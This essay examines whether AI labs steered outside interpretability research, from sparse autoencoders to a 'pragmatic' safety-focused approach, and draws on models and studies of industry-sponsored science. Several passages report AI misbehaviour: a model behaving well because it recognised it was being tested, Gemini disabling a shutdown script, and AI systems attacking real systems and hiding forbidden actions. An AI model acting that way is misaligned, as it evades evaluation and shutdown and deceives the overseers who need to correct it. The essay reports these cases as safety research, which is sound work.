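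The labs then trained SAEs at a scale few outsiders could afford. In May 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was selling at the time. That July, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of more than 400 SAEs. Its interpretability team had named two main goals in a 2024 progress update: scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. If the labs steered outsiders toward SAEs, they did so by making an existing idea look more promising and much cheaper to use.

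Another idea from MATS got less attention. In the LessWrong discussion of DeepMind's negative results, a participant in the 2023 program recalled a project that compared simple ways of finding a concept in a model. Subtracting the average activations for one group of examples from those for another worked well for classifying text and for changing the model's behavior. The results appeared as one figure in a larger paper, and the commenter now thinks they deserved a separate paper. Cunningham was working on SAEs in the same program at the time.

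Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of SAE papers that separates authors with lab ties from those without. Someone could easily make and repeat a rough count by searching preprint abstracts for both "sparse autoencoder" and "language model", sorting the results by month, and looking up the mentors, funders and employers of each paper's authors. They would need to divide the totals by the number of interpretability papers overall, because the field is growing.

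A count of papers that mention sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would miss those that use other names, such as "dictionary learning" or "transcoders". It would also lump together papers that try to improve SAEs, papers that merely use them and papers that criticize them. Papers take months to write, so the count would fall only some time after researchers changed their minds.

### Google DeepMind's test of SAEs

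Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already make some practical task easier. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks. They trained their probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of unfamiliar kinds. Four jailbreaks appeared in the training data, and two others appeared only in the test. The team also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters without answering it.

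An ordinary probe can draw on every number in an activation, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The team expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to avoid this problem and do better on unfamiliar prompts. But the ordinary probe did better, with nearly perfect results on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A probe with a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples, and one with about 20 did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones.

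The original SAEs had not been trained on real conversations, which might have put them at a disadvantage, but further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team also tried an ordinary probe on activations that an SAE had rebuilt from its features. This probe did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts too, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent.

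SAEs did help the team find faults in its data. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and differed in formatting, such as how often they ended in brackets, so a probe could have learned to recognize the formatting. The team fixed this before the main comparison. It thought it could probably have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

Smith and colleagues called their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also pointed to known defects of SAEs and to three negative results by others. Kantamneni and Engels had found that SAEs were of little benefit for probes, Eoin Farrell and colleagues had got poor results using SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues had found that SAEs did badly at controlling what a model writes.

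The first two papers had co-authors from Google DeepMind, including Arthur Conmy on the second. Wu's team was based at Stanford and had no co-author from the lab. Atticus Geiger, a member of that team, had already written a critical evaluation of SAEs with Maheep Chaudhary in 2024, so at least some outsiders reached a similar conclusion before the lab announced its own.

Outsiders had also raised doubts on theoretical grounds. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a model whose activations at one layer are replaced with an SAE's reconstruction usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Papers often made this loss look small by reporting it on a linear scale. Leo Gao, who had worked on SAEs at OpenAI, basically agreed. Nanda also thought it seemed true, but guessed that SAEs could still be useful.

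### Did the experiment test the right thing?

Sam Marks of Anthropic was glad that the team had run the experiment but disagreed about what it showed. Marks argued that even an SAE that split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that generalize better. The experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and they might not, for reasons unrelated to SAEs. Marks thought the failure counted more against interpretability in general than against SAEs.

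Marks considered a different test fairer, in which a person looks through the SAE's features and removes those that a classifier should ignore. Marks and colleagues had earlier done this to stop a classifier from using gender to guess people's occupations. Their method didn't need examples labeled by gender, while an ordinary probe for gender would have. However, someone later found that deleting gendered words worked well on the same task, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

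A member of the DeepMind team replied that the experiment was only one reason for the change. The few successes of SAEs seemed niche or contrived, and good uses for a method that was a big advance should have been easier to find. Slightly worse results would have been acceptable, but such a large gap in performance suggested that SAEs were failing to find the right concepts. Team members disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

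Marks accepted that people who had hoped SAEs would give a complete and accurate list of what is inside a model probably had "a big update to make". Marks had expected only an approximate tool and was still fairly content with SAEs. So two labs can give their mentees different advice based on the same evidence. Outsiders sometimes made the DeepMind team's conclusion sound harsher than it was. The team speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested in SAEs", but still wanted people to study the method's limitations and try to fix them.

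### What happened among mentors and their fellows

According to MATS, Nanda's doubts about ambitious interpretability went back to mid-2024, so his fellows could have heard about them months before researchers who relied on his team's posts. March 2025 is therefore a poor starting point for studying people close to the lab.

Kantamneni and Engels worked with Nanda during this period, but they do not seem to have set out to confirm his doubts. "We really wanted SAEs to win!" they wrote in their account of the project. They kept getting promising results that disappeared when they tried harder to find a strong alternative to SAEs. Nanda may have taught them to look for one, which would mean he steered how they did the research. But the experiments appear to have changed their minds about SAEs.

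The clearest change is in Nanda's stream, which moved from reverse engineering to any practical problem in making advanced AI safe. In his current MATS description, he suggests investigating why a model did something that looks concerning, or stopping models from realizing they are being tested. Applicants need Nanda's approval to enter the stream, so this description influences them much more than a blog post would.

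Conmy's stream has changed in the same way, though less completely. His MATS biography still mentions a particular interest in SAEs, but they are not among the three research areas he suggests to fellows. He writes that he enjoys being closely involved and that it is "somewhat easier for me to steer projects" than to teach fast execution from scratch. This is unusually direct evidence that a mentor affects what happens within projects, but it doesn't show that his fellows would otherwise have chosen different topics.

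People with ties to Anthropic stayed with SAEs for longer. Fifteen months after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a fellowship project by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson on "turn-averaged" SAEs. They wrote that SAEs had become "a valuable tool". Other researchers also kept publishing on SAEs, including on whether the features people find easiest to interpret are also the most useful for controlling a model. Researchers did not generally abandon SAEs after Google DeepMind changed direction, and the visible changes were mostly among people its staff mentored.

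### The call to join the pragmatic approach

On December 1, 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and five teammates published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They gave up complete reverse engineering as their main goal because progress, including their own, had disappointed them. They now start with a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and measure progress toward it with a "proxy task" on today's models. They try simple methods first and develop new ones only when those fail. They recommend limiting open-ended exploration, often to about two weeks, and then looking for a task that shows the value of the findings.

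The team's main example came from Anthropic, which ran its usual tests for misaligned behavior before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a rate of 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations associated with recognizing tests and subtracted it, and the measured rate rose to about 8%. SAEs were no better than this simpler method. The next day, Nanda opened a talk on the change with the same example.

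A Google DeepMind team investigated one model's behavior without needing access to its activations. In an experiment where Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve mathematics problems, the model sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, which pointed to confusion between two conflicting instructions rather than a drive for self-preservation. When they told the model that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

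Google DeepMind wanted more researchers, "both in industry and academia", to work this way and called on them to join. This is an open attempt to change the field by persuasion. The argument's influence goes beyond persuasion when mentors use it to decide whom to accept, funders use it to decide what to pay for, or labs use it to decide whom to hire.

Some funders, including Open Philanthropy, already had similar requirements. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has an entry for pragmatic interpretability, and the people it names include Sharkey, who is better known for more ambitious research, and the philosopher David Chalmers. The entry shows that the label spread quickly, but it is poor evidence that those people changed their work.

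### What critics feared would disappear

One commenter under the post objected to choosing research by its expected path to impact, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would make possible and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The commenter worried that much of AI safety research no longer even tried to solve the underlying problem, and that younger researchers might abandon that ambition without knowing what they had lost.

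Another participant replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that many people honestly expect such improvements to reduce the risk from AI substantially. A third pointed out that curiosity had also driven AI development, so following one's curiosity isn't automatically good for safety.

The DeepMind team had partly anticipated the objection. It conceded that basic science might produce the biggest breakthroughs and wanted some of the field to keep pursuing it. But it thought interpretability researchers already leaned toward basic science because they enjoyed it, so the next person to choose a project should probably pick a more practical one. The advice to move away from ambitious reverse engineering depends on how many people are doing it, and the team admitted that it was hard to tell whether the area was overcrowded.

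The team also responded to the suspicion that it had to prove its usefulness to Google. It said it had a lot of freedom to pursue long-term goals, and noted that outsiders such as Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt had argued for much the same approach. The best evidence on the team's side is that these outsiders made the case first, though a team can choose its goals sincerely and still work for a company that finds practical results easier to support.

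A later critic sees the pragmatic approach as a trap. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but funders and reviewers compare their results with those of people who don't. A method that teaches us something about the model but doesn't improve a safety measure will look like a failure. The critic's example is a tool that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. It might help an investigation, but it could also describe thoughts that were never there, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description.

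The team would answer that a proxy task can itself measure understanding. In one experiment, for example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to discover it. Predicting how a model will respond to a change would also count. This answers the criticism when researchers can devise such a task, but not when an idea is still too immature to test, and two weeks is a short time to develop a new idea. A funder could avoid this problem by judging some projects only on whether their explanations make correct predictions, without requiring them to outperform other methods.

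### Older complaints about a narrow field

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made a related criticism in his 2023 series *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He argued that AI safety researchers relied too much on small, hand-picked examples and too rarely showed that their tools helped engineers do anything. He also thought they had cut themselves off from other research and renamed old ideas. In 2024 he complained that Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet still did not test sparse autoencoders against other tools on practical tasks.

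Casper's criticism supports part of what DeepMind later recommended, but it is also a reason not to let one lab's recommendations guide the field. If too many people once followed a few well-known researchers into reverse engineering, they could make the same mistake with the pragmatic approach. Another commenter under DeepMind's post blamed the earlier dominance of reverse engineering partly on the community's reverence for Olah, and considered the disappointing outcome entirely foreseeable.

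Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe how this separation came about in *Mechanistic?* (2024) and distinguish several uses of the word "mechanistic". In its strict technical sense, it refers to explanations of the causes of a model's behavior. More loosely, people use it for any research on a model's internals. It can also mean only the work of a community that grew up around AI safety and the labs, even when researchers elsewhere use the same methods.

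Those researchers had been studying the internals of language models for years before the newer community formed. The clearest example is probes, which computational linguists used widely in the late 2010s to find out whether models represented grammar, while also debating what a successful probe proves. In 2025, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective. A field with closer ties to linguistics might have compared SAEs with probes sooner. The separation made it easier for a few prominent labs to define what counted as new, even if none intended to.

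### Three approaches that grew outside the labs

Causal abstraction started as university research at Stanford, in work by Geiger, Christopher Potts and colleagues. It tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third. We run it on 1, 2, 3 and again on 4, 5, 6. We then take the activations that supposedly hold the sum of the first two numbers in the second run, which is 9, and copy them into the first run. If we are right, the network should now answer

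9 + 3 = 12.

If the model still answers 6, or gives some other unexpected answer, we have the wrong algorithm or looked for it in the wrong place. Open Philanthropy later supported Geiger's group, but the basic method was already several years old by then. The same researchers helped produce the Stanford evidence against SAEs. Because their approach had separate origins, it gave the field an independent check on SAEs, which the labs were promoting.

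Jesse Hoogland's organization Timaeus pursues an agenda called developmental interpretability. One of the agenda's main tools measures roughly how freely a model's parameters can change without making its predictions worse. Sudden changes in this quantity can mark when a model learns something new, such as how to continue a pattern from earlier in a text.

Timaeus got its first funding through Manifund, a platform that gives selected people budgets to distribute as they see fit. In 2023 those people included Evan Hubinger, Hoogland's former mentor, who had recently joined Anthropic. Developmental interpretability did not come from a lab's agenda, but the people developing it had some contact with lab employees.

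Parameter decomposition came from Apollo Research, which Open Philanthropy helped fund. It looks for components that are each as simple as possible and that add up to a model's original parameters. The model should need only a few of them for any one input. Braun, Bushnaq, Sharkey and two others presented a first version in January 2025. One of the two, Jake Mendel, later worked at Open Philanthropy.

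Braun, Bushnaq and Sharkey then joined Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025 from investors including Anthropic. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about buying it or forming a partnership. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had left OpenAI and now works at Goodfire.

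In this case, outside research attracted a lab. It also shows that a successful approach can lose its independence. If a lab buys the main company pursuing an approach, that approach may get far more computing power, but outsiders may see less of the results. None of the three approaches depended on lab money at the start, but two depended on the small circle of philanthropists and advisors that supports much of AI safety, so a change of opinion in that circle could have stopped them early.

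### Anthropic's change in 2026

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly wanted to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and explaining how those parts interact. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team will concentrate on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalize.

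The reasons Lindsey puts first have more to do with changes in the models than with disappointment in old methods. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can catch less by reading what it writes. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. People investigating these incidents want to know what the model was "thinking", and its activations may help them find out.

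Many outside researchers would find it hard to follow this change even if they agreed with it. They can build monitors for open models, but they usually can't examine Claude's internals after an incident. Anthropic could share selected activations with them, or they could recreate similar incidents with open models. Otherwise, if the labs turn toward urgent problems of their own, outsiders could end up studying less relevant examples of the same problems.

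It is too early to see any effect of the announcement on outside research. Lindsey published it on December 3, 2026, and papers from the following weeks will mostly describe projects that began months earlier. But the team had been changing direction for a year, so its fellows could have changed with it before the announcement.

Recent fellowship projects are consistent with that. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*, a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. Anthropic's earlier version, the J-lens, calculates how small changes to activations affect the model's output and averages the result over many positions in a text. Some positions contribute mostly noise, so Kola Ayonrinde, who led the fellowship project, grouped similar activations and learned which groups to discard. The new version also includes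 an improvement called the R-lens, which had already appeared on LessWrong.

The following month, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether researchers could do without trained tools such as SAEs. It used individual neurons in open models to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behavior, and they helped auditors find behavior that someone had hidden in a model. SAEs had been largely a response to a problem that worried Olah in 2021, that a single neuron can have several meanings. A fellow at the company he co-founded was now arguing that neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed.

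Shone and Dunlap published ten days before Lindsey's announcement, and their emphasis on safety tasks fits the new priorities well. Three projects, from June, October and November, are too few to establish a trend. Fellows choose from ideas that Anthropic's mentors pitch, so their projects would very likely change when the mentors' interests did.

### Which explanation fits each change

| Change | Best-supported explanation | Where steering is still plausible |
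|---|---|---|
| The rise of SAEs, 2022 to 2024 | Outsiders and labs built on each other's ideas, and free tools then lowered the cost | The labs' papers and releases probably increased the number of people who took part |
| Doubts about SAEs, 2024 to 2025 | Shared evidence | Nanda's and Conmy's mentorship may have made their fellows test SAEs more strictly |
| The pragmatic approach, from 2025 | Shared goals, together with criticism that outsiders had made earlier | Mentors and funders select people and projects that fit the approach |
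| Anthropic's change in 2026 | Too early to say for most outsiders | Fellows' projects may have changed along with their mentors' priorities |

The timing shows that the rise of SAEs wasn't simply a case of outsiders copying a lab's idea, but we can't tell from it how popular SAEs would have become without the labs. Cunningham's work might have attracted many followers by itself, but training SAEs for large models would have remained expensive, and a newcomer in 2024 would have had fewer reasons to choose them.

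The best explanation for the doubts about SAEs is that outside researchers and Google DeepMind responded to the same evidence. People at Stanford and Apollo raised doubts before Google DeepMind cut back its research. Shared evidence explains less about what happened next, because Anthropic's fellows and others kept working on SAEs after reading the same results. A better explanation for why they continued while Google DeepMind cut back is that host labs' preferences influenced them, or that the labs selected people who already agreed with them.

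The spread of the pragmatic approach is harder to judge because OpenAI's 2023 grants, Casper's criticism and Open Philanthropy's call all came before DeepMind's post. One way to test the post's own effect would be to check whether outside interpretability papers compared their methods with a simple alternative more often after December 2025. A faster rise among people with Google DeepMind mentors would suggest steering or selection, while a similar rise everywhere would fit persuasion or shared evidence.

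Anthropic's announcement offers the cleanest test, provided someone records what outsiders are working on before they react. The test should compare Anthropic's current fellows, applicants who narrowly missed a place, and interpretability researchers with no connection to the company. If only the fellows change topics during 2026, mentorship would be the likely cause. If the unconnected researchers change topics at about the same rate in 2027, it may be for the reasons Lindsey gave, that models reveal less in writing and have begun to cause real incidents.

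## What models and studies of sponsored research show

Companies have sponsored medical research for decades, much longer than the few years they have sponsored interpretability research. Philosophers of science have used medical cases to work out how a company can change what a field believes without persuading or corrupting anyone. In 2017, Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner coined the term "industrial selection" for one such process, in which a company funds researchers whose methods already suit its interests.

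### The heart-drug case

Holman and Bruner's example concerns drugs for irregular heartbeats, which often come before an early death from a heart attack. In the 1970s researchers hoped that suppressing irregular heartbeats would save lives. Some tested whether patients on the drugs lived longer, while others tested only whether their heartbeats became more regular. According to an article in the magazine Zócalo Public Square, drug companies gave far more money to the researchers who measured heartbeats. These researchers published many papers correctly showing that the drugs made heartbeats more regular, and doctors began prescribing them.

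In 1989 a large trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), found that such drugs made patients more likely to die. Sensible Medicine's *Publication Bias and Therapeutic Fashion* puts the toll at one death for every 29 patients treated. Zócalo Public Square estimates that more than 100,000 people may have died before the danger became clear. The researchers had not faked anything, and without the companies they would have done less of the same kind of work.

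The delay also had causes other than company money. In a 2015 article for the James Lind Library, the cardiologist John Hampton recalled a trial of the drug lorcainide that his team began in 1980. Nine of the 48 patients on the drug died, compared with one of the 47 on a placebo. The team was studying heartbeats and attributed the difference to chance. Several journals rejected the paper, the team lost interest, and the results did not appear until 1993. Hampton blames publication bias and medical fashion, because cardiologists then assumed that a drug had to suppress irregular heartbeats to save lives. Some of the excess of heartbeat studies would therefore have existed without the companies, though it is hard to say how much.

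The same difficulty arises with a literature review that the sugar industry paid Harvard doctors to write in the 1960s. The review played down sugar's role in heart disease and emphasized fat. When researchers revealed the payment in 2016, many people concluded that the industry had bought the doctors' conclusions. Two historians replied that the doctors had blamed fat in earlier work, and that the main scientist who blamed sugar had received money from the dairy and egg industries. This reply defends the doctors well but doesn't clear the sugar industry, because industrial selection works by finding people who already agree.

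### Holman and Bruner's model

Holman and Bruner turned the idea into a computer simulation. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) describes and extends it.

1. Twenty scientists compare two treatments. The better one works 50% of the time and the worse one 45%.
2. Each scientist has a slightly different method. Some methods make a treatment look better than it is and others make it look worse, but the scientists don't know which. The program can make these differences large or small.
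3. Scientists use the treatment they think is better, and learn from their own results and their colleagues'.
4. A company wants the worse treatment to win. It funds scientists whose methods are likely enough to favor that treatment, and they produce more results.
5. Some scientists leave and newcomers replace them. Productive scientists attract more trainees, who take up their methods.

Even modest funding moved the community away from the better treatment. The company succeeded more easily when methods varied more, because it could choose from more methods that gave favorable results. If all the scientists had used the same method, the company would have had no reason to prefer one over another.

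Holman and Bruner added to their model an independent public funder that rewarded merit, and this made the problem worse. The funder judged merit by productivity, and the company's money had made the scientists it favored the most productive. The public funder did better when it ignored company-funded work. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a real funder could do this reliably, because scientists often disclose their funding poorly.

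They also object that the company in this model knows from the start which result each scientist's method tends to favor. In their own version, the company starts without this knowledge. It funds some of 100 scientists, sees what they find, and becomes more likely to fund those whose results it liked. Half the time it chooses at random to keep learning about the others. Over 400 rounds, the company could still disrupt agreement on the truth, and when methods varied widely it could lead most scientists to the false conclusion.

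Adding a funder that chose scientists entirely at random made it harder for the company to get its way, because the company then needed a more varied community of scientists. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto did not include a merit-based funder in their simulation, so their results don't directly compare a lottery with ordinary peer review.

### A worked example

A made-up field shows how quickly industrial selection can add up. The numbers are only an illustration, not an estimate for interpretability. Half of the researchers use method A and half use method B, and all are equally productive until a sponsor doubles the output of everyone who uses A. Newcomers choose a method in proportion to the work they see, and in each round they replace the whole field. If A's share is s in one round, its share in the next is

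s′ = 2s / (1 + s).

A's share rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89% over three rounds, although nobody changes their mind. If other funders raise the output of B's users by half each round, A's share reaches only about 70%.

Most fields change more slowly than this. If newcomers replaced a quarter of the researchers in each round, A would reach 62% after three rounds instead of 89%. A small, fast-growing field is closer to the original example because its newcomers soon outnumber its existing researchers.

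If A is the better method, though, this concentration is progress, because the sponsor has helped the field reach a good method sooner. Concentration alone therefore doesn't prove harm. To find out which method is better, someone would have to compare A with B on a task that matters. Even that comparison could be unfair by the third round, when only 11% of researchers would still be using B, with less money and probably worse tools. B might lose because few people had worked on it.

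There may also be no single better method. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* argues that scientists often judge the same methods by different but legitimate standards, which existing models have neglected. A researcher who wants to reverse engineer a model and one who wants to catch harmful requests could rank attribution graphs and probes in opposite orders, and both could be right. A sponsor that funds only one of these goals can then narrow the field without leading anyone to a false belief.

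### Settling too early without a sponsor

A field can also settle on a worse option when no company is involved. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a simulation to argue that this can happen because scientists share their results too widely. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain his model with doctors who have an old drug and a new one. The old drug works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but the doctors think the new drug's rate could be either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug that seems better to her. She then uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs based on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from.

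If every doctor hears from every other, one unlucky set of results can lead them all to drop the new drug. They then collect no more data on it, so they never discover their mistake. If each doctor hears from only two others, the bad news spreads slowly, so somebody usually keeps using the new drug, and better results eventually reach the rest. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right.

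The result depends on assuming that there are only two drugs, that the difference between them is tiny, that everyone judges them by the same measure, and that no doctor ever tries the drug she thinks is worse. Rosenstock and colleagues ran at least 10,000 simulations under each of several sets of conditions. With ten doctors, the advantage of having fewer connections fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

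In larger groups, limiting connections improved accuracy only slightly and made the group much slower. With 100 doctors and the original drugs, the fully connected group reached the right answer in 99.12% of simulations, taking 20 rounds on average. The sparsely connected group reached it in every simulation but took an average of 1,977 rounds. Fewer connections helped most when there were few doctors, each collected little data, and the drugs were hard to tell apart. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think it is better to have some people keep testing the less popular option, or to demand more evidence before giving up on it, than to restrict who sees the results.

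Zollman's historical example has also turned out to be weak. In the usual story, a large 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in people's stomachs, so researchers gave up for about 30 years on the correct theory that bacteria cause most ulcers. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) used software to analyze English-language research from the decade before Palmer's paper. They found that scientists had already abandoned the bacterial theory before the paper appeared, and they suspect that other historical examples would be hard to find.

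Experiments give the general idea more support. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, cites several in which groups solving a puzzle sometimes found better solutions when their members shared less information. He now concludes that a variety of approaches helps with hard problems but matters little for easy ones, and that preserving this variety slows agreement. People on their own also tend to explore too little, because whoever tries an unpromising option bears the loss if it fails, while everyone benefits if it succeeds.

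Interpretability is probably closer to the hard case than most sciences. It is a small field, researchers seldom test rival methods on the same practical task, and many of them read the same few labs' announcements. Once researchers abandon a method, they also stop learning what it could have done with better tools. But they did not all drop SAEs after Google DeepMind's negative results, so they seem either less tightly connected than Zollman's doctors or more stubborn.

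A variety of methods protects the community in Zollman's model but helps the company in Holman and Bruner's. These results are compatible because the models differ in who decides which methods get more resources. Zollman's doctors all have the same number of patients whatever they believe, while Holman and Bruner's company pays some scientists to do more research. A funder that wants a variety of methods therefore has to keep supporting them, not just attract varied applicants.

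### Studies of sponsorship in medicine

The strongest evidence on how sponsorship affects results comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion.

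Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. It found too little evidence to say whether company-sponsored studies reported fewer harms. The conclusions of company-sponsored studies were less likely to agree with their results, which suggests that some sponsors or researchers described their findings too favorably.

The company-sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment, so sloppy methods do not explain the difference. But the checks miss important decisions, such as comparing a drug with a weak rival or the wrong dose of a good one, measuring something easier to improve than survival, or leaving disappointing results unpublished. Cochrane attributes the difference to biases that the standard checks do not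 capture. Part of it may be innocent, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of products they already expect to work.

A more recent study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, covers 409 influential trials with company funding. Results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Another funder may make a trial more independent, but companies may also seek partners for riskier products.

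Even this record may be a poor guide to interpretability, because most interpretability research is not like testing a finished product. According to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (2013), researchers know less about how company funding affects basic science, but what they do know is "not reassuring".

### Company money among AI professors

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) measured how common company funding was among computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also recorded whether a company had paid for part of a professor's graduate training or had ever employed them, even as an intern.

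| Group | Had a company grant or award | Had any financial tie | Total in group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science professors | 77 of 149 with known funding (52%) | 125 of 148 with known ties (84%) | 267 |
| Professors with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 with known funding (58%) | 32 of 33 with known ties (97%) | 49 |

The percentages leave out many people whose websites had too little information. Of all 267 professors, 77 had a known grant or award and another 118 might have had one, so the true share could be from 29% to 73%. The four universities are among the most prestigious, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn that the figures may not apply elsewhere.

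They argue that companies can influence AI ethics by choosing which researchers to fund. But their data give little sign that companies favored people who write about ethics. Among all professors working on AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding (58%) had received a company grant or award, the same share as among those who write about ethics. Companies therefore seem to have been funding AI researchers in general.

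The study measures how many professors had ties to companies, but not the effects of those ties. It counts a small award from 20 years ago the same as a large current grant, and it doesn't compare what funded and unfunded professors went on to study. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge these limits and do not claim that companies set out to influence academics. They say they can't prove it without the kind of internal documents that lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release. They add that Google once questioned a critic's research because Oracle, a rival, had funded it, so companies evidently share the concern about funding when it comes from a competitor.

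### What carries over to interpretability

The medical finding about favorable results applies least directly to interpretability research. A drug trial can decide whether a company sells a product, but a paper about SAE features in an open model rarely affects a lab's sales. A lab may even prefer to hear that a method fails, because it can then stop spending money on it. The medical finding is more relevant when a paper evaluates the safety of a particular commercial model or tests a method important to a lab's reputation.

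The problem of what to measure applies more closely to interpretability. The heart researchers measured something that was supposed to predict survival and didn't. An interpretability researcher can likewise measure how accurately an SAE reproduces a model's activations, or how sensible its features look, and learn little about whether the SAE helps anyone catch a dangerous model. These easier measures can spread without any sponsor asking for them, if researchers who use them publish faster and funders and employers reward faster publication.

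Industrial selection applies most directly because all three of Holman and Bruner's conditions are present: interpretability researchers use different methods, labs choose whom to mentor and fund, and the field rewards productivity. A fellow who has had a lab's computing power and a well-known mentor will probably have a stronger record than an equally able person without them. A foundation that then judges both on their records may favor the fellow and unintentionally increase the lab's influence.

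The simulations also differ from the labs' situation in two important ways. The simulated company wants scientists to believe something false, whereas a lab generally benefits from knowing which safety methods work. The simulations also include only one company, while the labs have disagreed about methods and may pull researchers in different directions. The labs' influence is more worrying where they all want the same thing. For example, they might all prefer research that makes current models safer to sell over research that could show they should not build the next one.

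### Remedies and how they work

The worked example gives a rough idea of how strong some remedies are. In each row below, the sponsor still doubles the output of everyone who uses method A, and half the field uses A at the start.

| What other funders do | A's share after one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| Raise everyone's output by the same amount, equal to half of what an unfunded researcher produces | 63% | 74% | 82% |
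| Raise the output of B's users by half | 57% | 64% | 70% |
| Reserve one in five new places for B | 53% | 56% | 57% |

Reserved funds are the strongest remedy in the table because A's share would never go above 60%. But if A were better, at least 40% of researchers would be using the worse method. The models of hard problems support protecting variety only while the evidence is unclear. A funder could therefore protect an unfashionable method for five years, say in advance what would count as success, and then decide whether to continue. It would need reviewers who know the method well enough to spot applicants who had merely relabeled a popular one.

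Partial lotteries are closest to the second row. Reviewers first reject weak proposals, then draw the winners at random from the rest. This prevents small differences in reputation from deciding who gets money, but it doesn't favor neglected methods. If few people use B, few proposals for B will enter the draw, and reviewers who consider B a dead end may reject those first. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto call lotteries worth exploring, but want more modeling of their drawbacks before funders commit to them.

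Lotteries would also show how much fellowships steer research. A lab could admit its strongest fellowship applicants as usual and draw lots for the last ten places among 20 people it considers about equally good. The winners and losers would differ only by luck. If the winners' later research was consistently closer to the lab's agenda than the losers', the fellowship would be the likely cause. Ten people a year is a small sample, but several years of results would be better evidence than any comparison now available.

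Independent selection panels stop a sponsor from choosing whom it funds, as the British government's panel did with OpenAI's money. But the public funder in Holman and Bruner's model was also independent, and it made matters worse by rewarding productivity. A panel can reduce this problem by weighing what applicants achieved against the help they had. Three good papers by someone working alone may show more ability than six by someone with free computing and a lab's engineers. Panels can only make this comparison if applicants disclose their support.

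Grants that don't specify a topic reduce the steering that comes from topic lists and mentors' suggestions. Like unrestricted donations, they do much less about industrial selection. Having a lottery or an independent panel choose the recipients of these grants would address both problems, although some applicants would still guess what the reviewers like.

Longer grants give people time to persist with an idea after an early disappointment, as Rosenstock and colleagues recommend. They also let researchers take risks that mostly benefit others, which is hard to do on a four-month fellowship. But they also keep funding bad ideas for longer, and if most long grants go to people who use the popular method, those grants will make that method more dominant.

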